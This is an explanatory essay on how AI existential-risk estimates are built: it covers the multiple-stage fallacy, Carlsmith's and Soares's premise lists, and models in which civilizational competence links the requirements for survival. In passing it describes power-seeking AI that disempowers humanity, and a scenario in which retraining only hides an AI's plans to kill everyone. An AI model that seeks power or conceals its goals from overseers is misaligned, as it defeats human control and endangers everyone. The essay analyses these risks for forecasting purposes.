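# Civilizational competence as a single hidden variable in estimates of AI risk

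## How does a list of requirements become a probability of AI catastrophe?

Civilizational competence is how well a society's institutions, companies and researchers notice, understand and solve serious problems in time. It matters in debates about artificial intelligence because of how people estimate the danger. Some researchers expect AI systems far more capable than humans and fear that these could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects. Their estimates of the probability range from a few percent to above 90 percent.

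Many of those estimates start from a list of requirements. A pessimist lists the things that must go right for humanity to survive the arrival of very capable AI. Researchers must solve the problem of alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), companies must use the solution even when it costs them money, governments must restrain whoever refuses, and the list can go on for pages. If the items are independent, survival looks very unlikely. If one underlying factor, such as competence, decides most of them, survival may be much more likely than the length of the list suggests. The same reasoning applies to optimists' lists of everything that would have to happen before AI could destroy humanity.

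### How probabilities multiply

Two friends plan a picnic for Saturday. It requires dry weather, which has a probability of 60 percent, and the second friend has to come. The probability that she comes is 90 percent if the day is dry and 15 percent if it is wet. These two figures are conditional probabilities, meaning the chance of one thing given that another is true. Overall, the probability that she comes is 60 percent (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.6).

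Someone who knew only the two overall figures might multiply 0.6 by 0.6 and give the picnic 36 percent. That would be correct if the weather and the friend were independent, meaning that news about one would not change the probability of the other, as with two tosses of a coin. But she likes dry days, so the correct figure is 0.6 × 0.9, or 54 percent. The rule extends to any number of events, with P(B | A) standing for the probability of B given A:

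P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

This equation holds whether or not the events are independent. If a multiplied estimate is wrong, the error comes from the factors or from the choice of events.

An outcome is conjunctive if all of several conditions must hold, and disjunctive if any one of them is enough. The picnic is conjunctive and its failure is disjunctive, since either rain or an absent friend can spoil it. The probability of failure is one minus the probability of success, or 46 percent. Likewise, "AI ruin is disjunctive" and "survival is conjunctive" are the same claim, because if survival needs ten things, the lack of any one of them brings ruin. An essay that includes both statements therefore gives only one reason for pessimism.

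### Six premises and two very different answers

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out a much-discussed list of requirements for catastrophe in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or strategy, and that make plans with a realistic understanding of what power would do for them. He gave six premises that together amount to catastrophe by 2070, estimated the probability of each assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the probabilities to get about 5 percent. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 percent.

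Carlsmith asked readers to treat the numbers as tentative. When he used low and high guesses for every premise, the resulting probability ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent, and his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group known for its pessimism about AI, thought the figure was far too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), he gave his own off-the-cuff probabilities for the same premises.

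| Premise, given the ones above it | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070 such systems are possible and affordable to build | 65% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 90% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
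| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans | 40% | 95% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| Product | about 5% | about 69% |

Carlsmith and Soares differ by no more than a factor of 2.4 in any row, yet the products of their estimates differ thirteenfold. Little of that gap comes from when they expect the systems to become possible. If the systems do become possible, Carlsmith's remaining figures imply an 8 percent chance of catastrophe and Soares's imply 81 percent. They disagree about how hard alignment is and whether people would contain the damage, and Soares attributed some of the second disagreement to different views of civilizational competence.

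Carlsmith's appendix compresses the argument into three premises: the systems become possible, aligned ones are harder to build than misaligned ones, and the misaligned systems that people deploy cause the catastrophe. His figures of 65, 35 and 20 percent again give about 5 percent. Soares answered 85, 95 and 95, which gives 77 percent, compared with 69 percent on the six-premise list. The short list leaves out the incentives premise, but Soares was certain of that premise, so the two lists described much the same event for him. He had guessed beforehand that the longer list would give a lower figure. Carlsmith's two versions agree, but he had tried to make them agree, so the match is weak evidence that the length of the list didn't affect his estimate.

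### The multiple-stage fallacy

Soares blamed his eight-point gap on an error that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, had named the multiple-stage fallacy in March 2016. People commit it when they split an outcome into many stages and multiply middling probabilities without properly conditioning each one on the earlier stages, which makes the outcome look improbable. Yudkowsky's example was an election forecast.

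In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver thought Trump had to get through six stages, which Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* lists as the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. In an explanation excerpted in Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015), Silver said that a 50 percent chance at each stage comes to about 2 percent overall, or 1 in 64. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. With two left, Silver's scheme implied a 25 percent chance, while people betting in prediction markets put it at 74 percent.

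Yudkowsky thought Silver had probably pictured the Trump of August 2015, a candidate Silver considered weak, trying to collect delegates the next spring. Silver should have pictured a Trump who had already got through the early contests. A candidate who manages that is probably strong for some reason the forecaster missed, and that reason will keep helping him. Yudkowsky thought even people who know the rule about conditional probabilities make this mistake, because an imagined surprise changes their minds less than a real one does.

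He added that people often overlook other routes to an outcome, so they treat optional stages as required. For example, Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage that the sixth, a convention fight, never took place, according to Arbital.

People also avoid extreme numbers. Someone who wants to look reasonably uncertain might give every stage about 50 percent. With n stages, the resulting probability is 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5 percent for three stages, 1.6 percent for six, and less than 0.1 percent for ten. The answer then depends on how many stages the question is divided into. Six numbers drawn at random between 10 and 90 percent would also have an average product of 1.6 percent. Higher guesses only slow the decline, since ten stages at 80 percent each still give 11 percent.

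Soares pointed out that Carlsmith's 5 percent falls between the values that pure fence-sitting would yield for three steps and for six. This is only a reason for suspicion, because a sound calculation could give the same figure. He proposed that conditional probabilities should become more extreme as a list goes on, until splitting the event into more stages no longer lowers the total. He argued that if two surprising things have already happened in a row, a common cause probably produced both and will produce the next. In Trump's case, the markets' 74 percent implied roughly 90 percent for one remaining stage and 80 percent for the other. Yudkowsky observed that those figures would have sounded reckless without a market to point to.

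It is less clear how much the Trump case shows about the method. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reports that in May 2016 Silver conceded that his early forecasts had been overconfident and were not based on a statistical model. The discussion thread *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016) reproduces a passage in which he said that 10 or 15 percent would have been entirely appropriate. By that estimate, the 2 percent was too low by a factor of five or more, though Trump was still an underdog. A single nomination cannot show whether the stages caused the error or whether Silver's rough guesses would have been wrong in any format.

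### The case for reasoning in stages

Yudkowsky recommended never reasoning this way. The best reply came from Jeff Kaufman, whose estimate for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope that later technology can revive them) Yudkowsky had cited as an egregious instance of the fallacy. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) replied that each of his figures was conditional on the earlier steps going well. He had looked for alternative routes to revival and found none that was likely. He had also wanted cryonics to work, and had decided in advance what probability would persuade him to sign up. But he admitted that his first attempt had so many "other" categories that unnamed mishaps added up to a 75 percent chance of failure, a flaw he later corrected.

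Kaufman argued that the method makes people think through what has to happen, which counters the habit of expecting plans to run smoothly. Businesses use it to predict what share of people who see an offer will buy, and in his experience it is much more accurate for this than a single overall guess. A comment under Yudkowsky's reposted essay quotes a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, who remembered the top forecasters using the method "all the time".

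This defence refutes the advice never to multiply probabilities, but it is less useful for estimating AI risk. A shop can count how many customers reached the payment page and how many of those paid, so it can estimate the conditional probability directly. Nobody has such counts for civilizations that built misaligned AI.

Another commenter on the same essay showed how hard the conditioning can be, even for a careful person. Kaufman's numbers implied about a 3 percent chance that getting frozen and staying frozen would go well. If it did go well, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having grown into a large and successful field, and somebody would then also be more likely to develop the technology for revival. An estimator with some thirty steps would have to think of such reasons and account for them in every later step.

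### When survival gets the long list

A pessimist can make the same mistake with survival as the outcome. In an example from Soares, humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the alignment problem is fairly easy, and the research culture attends to alignment competently. Someone trying to be modest might give these conditions probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent, then multiply them to get a 22.5 percent chance of survival. Soares used these numbers to show what such an argument feels like from the other side, and did not endorse them.

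Longer lists make the effect severe. Suppose the correct probability of a good outcome is 90 percent, and a critic divides that outcome into 24 things that must all go right. If a reader gives each a seemingly generous 95 percent and treats them as independent, the product is 0.95²⁴, or 29 percent. To get back to 90 percent, the reader would have to give every item about 99.6 percent, and few people would be that confident about 24 separate claims about the future of AI. The need for such high figures suggests that the items are not independent.

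Max Harms, a MIRI researcher and himself a pessimist, built another example from calendar years. For each of the next hundred years, someone estimates the chance that humanity survives superintelligent AI that year, given that it survived the years before. They answer 99 percent each time because that sounds sensible for a distant year they know nothing about. Together, these answers imply a 63 percent chance that AI kills everyone, solely because the same guess was repeated a hundred times.

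Harms was criticizing an optimist, a blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog. In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, the blogger had put the chance of extinction from misalignment at 2.6 percent. He got this figure by multiplying the probabilities of five stages: a 90 percent chance that people build superintelligent agents, 30 percent that ordinary training leaves them misaligned, 30 percent that better methods also fail, 40 percent that no near miss leads to a shutdown, and 80 percent that the AI can then defeat humanity. The blogger knew about the fallacy, and replied that he had conditioned each stage on the earlier ones and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply when an argument needs many things to be true.

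Harms did not think it was enough to say that the estimates were conditional. The blogger had defended his middling numbers partly by taking an outside view of each step, citing how uncertain such questions generally are. But a step deep inside a specific scenario needs an estimate made for that scenario, which general caution cannot supply. This is a strong objection, and it applies equally to a pessimist who marks each item on a long list of requirements "maybe".

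### Which outcome should get the list?

Carlsmith had tried to guard against framing effects by restating his argument in positive terms, and had found a 95 percent chance of avoiding the catastrophe. This did not persuade Soares, because the positive version is disjunctive. Any one of six conditions is enough for humanity to escape: the systems prove impossible, nobody has much reason to build them, alignment is easy enough, and so on. Someone who is undecided and gives each condition 50 percent will conclude that humanity is safe with a probability of 63 in 64. The 95 percent figure only restates the original 5 percent estimate. Soares asked for a conjunctive account of survival to compare with the conjunctive account of catastrophe, and then an honest attempt to reconcile the two.

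The two kinds of list are hard to reconcile partly because Carlsmith's six premises are jointly sufficient for catastrophe, while a list of requirements gives conditions necessary for survival. Catastrophe could also happen without all six premises being true, so the product of their probabilities is a minimum for the risk. Carlsmith acknowledged this and thought the missing scenarios might add a percentage point or two. Meeting every requirement may not be enough for survival, so the product of the requirements' probabilities is a maximum for the chance of survival, provided that every requirement really is necessary. Carlsmith doubted that Soares's three requirements all are. He replied that humanity might survive with less than 20 years' notice, and that a research community of no great competence might still solve an easy version of the problem.

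His own list is open to a similar challenge, because a break in one link does not by itself make humanity safe. Alignment could turn out to be easy, but a company under pressure from competitors could still skip it. And even if one dangerous system fails to seize power, a lasting good outcome requires that nobody later deploys one that succeeds. People who start from that goal tend to think survival requires more than catastrophe does. In December 2025, in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky was still calling the 5 percent the product of a "blatant Multiple Stage Fallacy".

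Carlsmith replied to Soares that some arguments are more conjunctive than others. For example, the prediction that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery, should be split into parts whose probabilities are multiplied. In his view, whether a long list is appropriate depends on the argument, and the skill lies in dividing the argument where its uncertainties are separate. If one factor drives several premises, it should become a premise itself. To estimate Trump's chance of winning the nomination, one would ask how likely he was to be a really effective campaigner, and then how likely he was to win if he was and if he was not.

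This principle seems correct, but it does not justify the original 5 percent, because none of the six premises is a factor of that kind. Carlsmith told Soares that he hoped to try versions of the argument built around such factors. His candidates included a fast take-off in AI capabilities and "general civilizational incompetence".

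## What is the argument that one variable drives every requirement?

Soares had asked Carlsmith for an account of everything that must go right for humanity to survive, and in July 2022 Soares wrote his own. He thought that most of the ways the future could go end in ruin, and he put the probability of ruin from misaligned AI at more than 90 percent "in our lifetimes". He rejected two misreadings of his view. People kept telling him that they couldn't follow his confidence, because he seemed to think humanity would have to pull off an elaborate balancing act to destroy itself. Others took him to mean that catastrophe was unlikely but worth attention because so much was at stake.

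### What has to go right

Soares listed about fourteen requirements in three groups. The first group concerns the state of the world. There must be a way to use an early, still controllable AI system to prevent the world's destruction, and a leading developer must know of the plan and accept it. The developer also needs time to build such a system, align it and use it. Soares thought this very likely required either that only one organization could build very capable AI for several years, or that every organization able to build it was cautious, friendly and careful not to hurry the others. Governments must also not make mistakes that stop whoever is trying to help.

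On the technical side, alignment researchers must be central to developing the AI, and they must foresee every lethal problem early enough to solve it. They must do much of this work without a very capable AI to study, unless the world can delay deploying a misaligned one until they finish.

The remaining requirements concern the leading organization. Its managers have to tell real alignment solutions from fake ones, probably under great time pressure and while experts disagree. Its staff have to notice warning signs, and may need high status for colleagues to listen. The team must not split up and take the technology to rivals, or leak what it knows.

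Soares gave no probability for any single item and did not calculate his figure for ruin by multiplying, although giving each of the fourteen items an 80 percent chance and multiplying would produce a survival estimate of about 4 percent, which would fit that figure. He called the list a toy model. Some items can stand in for others, since a good enough technical solution might make up for a badly run team. Humanity might also avoid the problem, for example by learning to run detailed copies of human brains on computers before anyone builds very capable AI. He was pessimistic about such escapes, but the survival estimate must be at least as high as the probability that one of them works, however many requirements are on the list.

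He left deliberate misuse of AI off the list because, he wrote, if humanity had cleared all the other hurdles, he would feel fairly optimistic that the people in charge were reasonable. His reasoning is that an organization that had managed all of that would probably be sensible and would handle the next problem too. The same reasoning from a common cause applies to the items on the list.

### The objection Soares raised against himself

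Soares had accused Carlsmith of making catastrophe look improbable by splitting it into stages. His own argument about survival was open to the same objection, and he raised it himself: the requirements are probably correlated, so one can't simply multiply their separate probabilities. He agreed that they are correlated, especially "through the fact that the world is derpy", meaning clumsy and foolish. As evidence he cited the American government's response to Covid-19 and the small share of AI researchers who work on alignment.

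He concluded that survival is more likely than the product of the separate probabilities, because success with one problem is evidence that humanity can solve the others. He also concluded that, however many more problems he listed, his survival estimate could not fall below the probability that he was wrong about humanity's present or future competence. This lower limit is the survival floor. Suppose someone adds a fifteenth requirement, that the leading developer protects its computers from thieves. The addition hardly changes the estimate, because a civilization that could meet the other fourteen requirements would probably meet this one too, and one that could not meet them would already have failed.

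Soares's wording makes the floor a little too high. Even if he is wrong and humanity is competent, the problem might still be too hard to solve. Strictly, the floor is the probability that humanity is competent multiplied by the chance that a competent civilization survives.

None of this made him optimistic, because he thought the world was deep in a "competence-hole" and that no single shock would get it out. After the 2012 American presidential election, he saw pressure building in the electorate and cautiously hoped it would push both parties somewhere he liked. He was right about the pressure, but the 2016 election followed. He concluded that shocks tend to leave the world in a stranger state, seldom the one its critics hoped for.

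The correlation also counts against a common kind of optimism. Soares observed that technical people know their own field is doing badly but imagine that policy people have their side under control, while policy people imagine the reverse. He compared this to Gell-Mann amnesia, in which readers notice that a newspaper gets their own subject wrong but still trust it on other subjects. If general competence drives both fields, each group should treat the problems it sees in its own field as evidence of problems in the other.

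### Where the remaining probability lies

Soares gave three reasons why he still assigned some probability to survival. He might be wrong about humanity's overall competence in the near future. His whole model might be badly mistaken for some other reason. Or humanity might get through this particular obstacle course anyway, though he gave that only a "teeny chance".

By Soares's own account, very little of his survival estimate comes from the chance that a civilization as incompetent as he believes ours to be would meet every item on the list. His allowance for a mistaken model covers errors he could not identify, so arguments about particular requirements do little to change it. The remaining factor is his judgment about competence, and he said the only variable he knew of that could overturn his whole argument was whether humanity would rapidly become much more competent about very capable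 AI than it appears to be about everything else.

The list explains why an incompetent civilization would fail, since it would have so many opportunities to. But the figure of over 90 percent depends on how sure Soares is that civilization is incompetent and will stay so. If a competent civilization would survive four times out of five, the total probability of survival can be below 10 percent only if the probability of competence is below 12.5 percent. With the same odds, someone who accepted every item on the list but thought competence as likely as not would have to put survival at 40 percent or more.

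His evidence was mostly about how governments and institutions handle other problems, but the variable that could overturn his argument was competence in handling AI. His evidence is a guide to that competence only if institutions that do badly at one kind of problem tend to do badly at others.

### Carlsmith's version of the idea

Carlsmith had proposed making a shared factor into a premise a year earlier, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He suggested civilizational incompetence as the factor, but only with a "maybe". Another candidate was that "Eliezer is right about stuff in general". This would also link the premises, but through how much one trusts Yudkowsky's judgment rather than through a common cause. Carlsmith wanted any such argument to allow for catastrophe even without the shared factor.

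He was already considering one such correction. He told Soares that he had been thinking about revising his 40 percent estimate that a trillion dollars of damage would lead to mass disempowerment, because the worlds with that much damage and the worlds with mass disempowerment might overlap more than he had allowed.

The two men also disagreed about the factor itself. Soares predicted that the last stage of AI development would be more like *Catch-22*, a novel in which everyone fumbles, than *Saving Private Ryan*, a film in which soldiers dutifully carry out a clear mission. In his examples, an AI system is drawing up plans to kill all humans, so its developers retrain it until the plans stop appearing, although critics warn that this only hides them. Worried employees have too little influence to stop the project. A government gets hold of a copy and uses it recklessly, and the original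 team decides that deploying its own unsafe system is the lesser risk.

Carlsmith found the last of these quite imaginable. He did not think the world was like *Saving Private Ryan* either, but he guessed that Soares was more pessimistic about its competence, and he proposed turning their difference into specific predictions. If the head of a leading laboratory literally saw an AI system planning to kill everyone, he expected a much bigger reaction than another round of training. He was less sure how people would react to subtler signs, and thought much would depend on how hard the companies were racing. He also thought some behavior that might be called incompetent could help, such as public suspicion of new technology or a fierce backlash against small accidents.

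When Carlsmith tried to explain why his estimate was so much lower than Soares's, he listed competence as only one of many reasons. He gave more weight than Soares did to the chances that alignment is easy, that very capable AI arrives late or gradually, that people can correct their mistakes, and that the whole discussion is confused in some important way. Together, these possibilities made him doubt premises that Soares held with over 90 percent confidence. On this view, the risk depends on several hidden variables rather than one, and a favorable value of any of them could help humanity survive.

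In 2021 Soares said that most of the survival probability in his shorter calculation came from having more time than he expected. Of its 23 percentage points, 15 were the chance that the relevant AI systems would not be possible by 2070, and he would have given humanity much better odds if they came later than that. Time is therefore another candidate, besides competence, for the variable that matters most. The two overlap, because a well-coordinated civilization could delay deployment while researchers finished their work, though Soares doubted that ours could. But how hard very capable AI is to invent depends on the technology as well as on competence.

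### Three pillars

Alex Lintz, who had discussed the model with Soares, soon published a version with fewer parts. Its three pillars are technical alignment research, safety-conscious deployment decisions, and coordination among the organizations that could deploy very capable AI. In one of his scenarios, the leading AI companies form a coalition with a large lead and competent managers, and the American government breaks it up for violating antitrust law. One of the companies then deploys its system early because it fears the others will, and humanity loses.

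Lintz treated the pillars as partial substitutes. In his illustration, victory takes 100 points, which could come in nearly equal shares from all three pillars or almost entirely from one. Each pillar generally still needs a minimum number of points, because even a cheap and simple alignment method is useless if the leading developers don't adopt it.

He expected success on the pillars to be correlated, and described two ways this could happen. A world that was more competent, or understood the risk better, would do better on all three. Progress on one pillar could also directly help another. For example, if researchers learned to read an AI system's thoughts reliably, developers could easily see whether it was safe to deploy. In his scoring system, a technical advance worth 60 points might bring another 60 for deployment decisions with little extra effort. Only the first way involves a hidden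 common cause, because the second would make success on the pillars correlate even among equally competent worlds.

In a footnote, Lintz warned against multiplying 10 percent by 10 percent by 10 percent, because success and failure on the pillars are correlated. If all three were strictly necessary, the resulting 0.1 percent chance of success would be right only for independent pillars. If they always succeeded or failed together, the chance would be 10 percent, which is the maximum because all three cannot succeed more often than any one of them does.

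Lintz also made explicit Soares's background assumption that if anyone deploys a misaligned AI system of this kind, it will almost certainly kill everyone. A critic of Soares had objected that he treated this as nearly certain without listing it as a premise. A commenter on Lintz's model asked what would change if humanity could keep the first generation or two of such systems under control, and proposed additional pillars for that case, including effective government, international cooperation and cybersecurity. Competence would therefore still matter, but more of it would be competence at containing AI than at aligning it.

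### The argument since 2022

Soares still has a low opinion of the world's competence, but in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* he makes a different claim, about what happens if somebody builds superintelligent AI. In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a reviewer found three explicit premises in the book: such an AI could destroy humanity, it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect, and all existing plans to prevent this are doomed. Soares also said, on the podcast behind Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), that building superhuman AI soon, with anything like modern methods, "would be a death sentence".

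A conditional claim of this kind can be true whether or not humanity is competent enough to refrain from building the AI. Turning it into a forecast requires estimating the probability that governments will stop the race, which depends on competence. The proposed route to survival has also changed. In 2022 Soares mostly described a developer that solves alignment and uses its AI to protect the world. The book calls for an international halt, which does not require anyone to solve alignment first but does require a great deal from governments.

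Soares and Yudkowsky have some hope on that point. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the book's online supplement, calls it a fantasy that a big enough shock would suddenly make the world act sensibly, much as Soares had argued in 2022. But it also says that things are not hopeless, since humanity can choose not to build superintelligence, and it urges governments to prepare before any shock arrives. *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, also in the supplement, describes early conversations with officials in Washington as promising. Reviewers at Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas project, thought the book's fourteenth chapter was more hopeful than they were, and doubted that the world could delay superintelligence until alignment was assured.

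Examples in the supplement make it harder to treat competence as one quantity. Soares and Yudkowsky contrast AI companies with NASA, which traced the probable causes of the fatal Apollo 1 fire and later landed six crews on the moon, and with American aviation regulators, whose investigations keep fatal accidents below one per twenty million flight hours. The same country produced those institutions and the pandemic response that Soares deplores. Soares might reply that competence of this sort is rare and that AI development shows no sign of it. In an interview for Bateman and Soares's *Will AI Kill Us All?* (2025), he recalled that people once assured him that only highly trained gatekeepers would ever be allowed to talk to an advanced AI, but said that companies in practice put their systems on the internet as soon as they could.

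### The argument step by step

Competence in this argument is a latent variable, meaning that nobody observes it directly but it influences several things people can observe. The simplest version of the argument allows it only two values, so the world is either a competent world or a low-competence world.

1. Humanity survives the arrival of very capable AI only if it meets many separate requirements.
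2. Civilizational competence influences all of these requirements, and they are independent of each other once its level is fixed.
3. A competent world would very probably meet them all and survive.
4. A low-competence world would almost certainly fail at least one of them, and humanity would not survive.
5. Therefore the probability of survival is close to the probability that the world is competent when it matters, and adding requirements to the list barely lowers it.
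6. The world shows little competence about AI today and is unlikely to become competent in time.
7. Therefore humanity will probably not survive.

Steps 1 to 5 assume nothing about how competent the world is, so optimists and pessimists can both accept them. A model that satisfies step 2 is called a one-factor model, and it is stricter than what Soares wrote. He said that the requirements were "especially" correlated through competence, which leaves room for other links, such as Lintz's example of a technical advance that makes deployment decisions easier.

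Soares did not state step 3 outright either, but his floor makes little sense without it. He expected alignment to be too hard for the time available, but he had told Carlsmith in 2021 that he did not expect it to be harder than every technical problem humanity had ever faced. Lintz likewise understood the view at MIRI to be that the pillars are very hard to achieve in practice but not terribly hard in principle, and that a more competent world might well achieve them.

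Carlsmith disagrees with Soares about step 6, because he is more hopeful about the world's competence. He also doubts step 4, because he thinks an easy alignment problem or a frightened public might save even a low-competence world. If he is right, humanity's chances are better than the probability that it is competent.

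## Why does a shared cause turn a product into a single probability?

Step 5 of the argument is arithmetic, which a jar of jelly beans can illustrate. The beans in the jar are all red, all green or all blue, and the three colors are equally likely. If somebody draws 100 beans, the chance that all of them are blue is 1/3. Once the first bean is blue, the rest must be too, so the product rule multiplies 1/3 for the first bean by 1 for each of the other 99. Treating the draws as independent would instead give (1/3)¹⁰⁰, a decimal with 47 zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit.

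The beans match because whoever filled the jar used one color, not because they affect each other. If competence determined the outcome of every requirement this completely, meeting 100 requirements would be as likely as meeting one.

### Two jars, two worlds

Competent institutions sometimes fail and incompetent ones sometimes succeed, so in a more realistic version each jar holds a mix of beans. In the jar that stands for a competent world, 99 percent of the beans are blue. In the jar that stands for a low-competence world, 30 percent are. Someone picks a jar without seeing inside, with a 20 percent chance of getting the competent world, and draws ten beans, putting each one back before drawing the next. Each draw stands for a requirement, and humanity survives if all ten beans are blue.

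Let h be the probability that the world is competent. Let a be the chance that a competent world meets any one requirement, b the same chance for a low-competence world, and n the number of requirements. In a one-factor model the requirements are independent at any given level of competence, so a competent world meets all of them with probability aⁿ and a low-competence world with probability bⁿ. Weighting each world by its probability gives the two-state model:

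Survival = h·aⁿ + (1 − h)·bⁿ

The figures of 20, 99 and 30 percent are only illustrations, since nobody has measured these quantities. They give each requirement an overall chance of 43.8 percent (0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.3). If ten such requirements were independent, the chance of meeting them all would be 0.438¹⁰, or about 0.026 percent. The two-state model gives 0.2 × 0.99¹⁰ + 0.8 × 0.3¹⁰, or 18.1 percent, about 700 times higher.

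Almost all of that 18.1 percent comes from the competent world. The low-competence world adds about five chances in a million. When a is close enough to 1 that aⁿ stays near 1, and b is low enough that bⁿ is near 0, the product of many probabilities reduces to roughly h, the single probability that the world is competent.

For the product to reduce to roughly a single probability, a low-competence world has to be fairly bad at the tasks, but not hopeless at any one of them, because its chances of failure accumulate over a long list. If b, its chance of meeting each requirement, were 80 percent, it would meet all ten about 11 percent of the time, and total survival would rise to 26.7 percent. Carlsmith's doubt about step 4 is, in effect, that b may be high or the list of real requirements may be short.

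The product rule gives the same 18.1 percent when each factor is conditional on humanity having met the earlier requirements. The first requirement has a 43.8 percent chance of being met. If humanity meets it, the world is more likely to be a competent one, so the chance of meeting the second rises to 61.2 percent. The chance is 80.5 percent for the third, 92.1 percent for the fourth, and 99.0 percent for the tenth. Soares had told Carlsmith to expect this pattern. Using 43.8 percent for all ten requirements is a mistake because it ignores the evidence of competence from earlier successes.

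### The general inequality

Competence need not have only two levels. Let C be the chance that humanity meets a single requirement, given how competent it really is. Since nobody knows how competent it is, C is uncertain, and E[C] stands for its average over all the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. If every requirement has the same chance C, survival is the average of Cⁿ, and for any list:

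E[Cⁿ] ≥ (E[C])ⁿ

Someone who assumes the requirements are independent would estimate the right-hand side. If the requirements share a cause, the correct figure is the left-hand side, which is never lower.

With two requirements, the average of C² equals the square of C's average plus the variance of C, which measures how widely C is spread and cannot be negative. In the example, the probability of survival with two requirements is 26.8 percent, of which 19.2 percentage points come from multiplying the averages and 7.6 from the variance. The inequality also holds for longer lists because the curve of Cⁿ bends upward, so very high values of C raise the average by more than low values reduce it. The two sides are equal only if there is a single requirement or no uncertainty about C.

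Any two requirements in the example have a correlation of only 0.31, on a scale where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that they always succeed or fail together. A correlation that weak would be easy to overlook when comparing two requirements, but over ten it produces the 700-fold difference.

The inequality also holds when some requirements are harder than others, as they are in reality. Esary, Proschan and Walkup proved the general rule in *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application* (1966), a report for Boeing's research laboratories. They called variables "associated" if any two quantities that depend on them, and never fall when they rise, have a covariance of zero or more. They proved that independent variables are associated, and that quantities that never fall when associated variables rise are associated too. Suppose that whether humanity meets each requirement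 depends on its competence and on some luck specific to that requirement, that all of these are independent of each other, and that more competence or better luck never hurts. The requirements are then associated, and the probability of meeting all of them is at least the product of their separate probabilities. *Association of Random Variables, with Applications* (1967) gives a version of the theory that also covers variables with infinitely many possible values.

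The condition that competence never hurts may not hold, because some of Soares's requirements could conflict. Somebody has to restrain reckless developers, but governments must not stop a careful developer who could help, and a government with the power to restrain the reckless ones could also stop the careful one. In the extreme case, two requirements each have a 50 percent chance of being met, but meeting one always means missing the other. Multiplying gives a 25 percent chance of meeting both, when the true chance is zero. A skilled government might be able to tell careful developers from reckless ones, which would remove the conflict, but then the relevant competence includes good judgment as well as the ability to act.

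### One very hard requirement is enough for pessimism

As with Lintz's three pillars, the chance of survival also cannot exceed the probability of the least likely requirement. In the example this upper limit is 43.8 percent, and the chance of survival would reach it only if the ten requirements always succeeded or failed together.

Pessimists can use the ceiling to reply without a long list of requirements. If one of the ten requirements has only a 10 percent chance of being met in either world, perhaps because it depends on a fact of nature that no institution can change, the probability of survival falls from 18.1 to 1.8 percent. Competence doesn't affect that requirement, so its probability still multiplies the rest in the ordinary way. A pessimist who accepts the correlation can therefore still defend a very low estimate, but has to argue that a particular obstacle would defeat even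 a competent civilization.

### How firm is the survival floor?

Soares put the floor for the chance of survival at the probability that he was wrong about humanity's competence. In the two-state model that probability is h, which is 20 percent in the example. The chance of survival is already below 20 percent with ten requirements, and it drops to 7.3 percent with 100. With ten requirements, it is 7.0 percent if a competent world meets each one only 90 percent of the time.

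Those two results are close because in both cases a competent world would miss one requirement on average, which leaves only a little over a one-in-three chance that it misses none. The floor stays near h only if a competent world would probably meet every requirement on the list. To have a 90 percent chance of meeting all the requirements on a list of fourteen, about the length of Soares's, it must meet each one about 99.25 percent of the time. On a list of 100, it must meet each one 99.9 percent of the time. Few human institutions have been that reliable on problems they were facing for the first time.

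One reason the floor is stronger than these figures suggest is that a list can get longer without the task getting harder. If someone splits a requirement into ten smaller steps, a world with a 99 percent chance of meeting the original requirement should have about a 99.9 percent chance at each step. Keeping a at 99 percent for every step would repeat the multiple-stage fallacy inside the competent world. Only new requirements, separate from everything already on the list, can lower the estimate.

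The other is that humanity may survive some failures. If there are 100 requirements and a world survives as long as it misses no more than three, the probability of survival in the example is 19.6 percent, compared with 7.3 percent when it must meet them all. So the floor depends more on how many requirements are fatal to miss than on how many there are.

### If competence comes in degrees

Assuming only two kinds of world is a simplification, and it matters more for Soares's floor than for the inequality. Suppose instead that C is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The probability of survival is then 1/(n + 1), which is 9.1 percent for ten requirements.

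Suppose humanity's competence and the difficulty of each of ten requirements are numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1, and humanity meets a requirement if its competence is higher than the difficulty. Humanity then meets all ten only if its competence is the largest of the eleven numbers. Each number is equally likely to be the largest, so the chance is 1 in 11. If the ten outcomes were independent, the chance would be 1 in 1,024, because humanity has a 50 percent chance of meeting each requirement.

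| Number of requirements | Independent, 43.8% each | Two worlds | Competence anywhere from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.8% | 43.8% | 50% |
| 3 | 8.4% | 21.6% | 25% |
| 10 | 0.026% | 18.1% | 9.1% |
| 30 | below 0.00001% | 14.8% | 3.2% |
| 100 | effectively zero | 7.3% | 1.0% |

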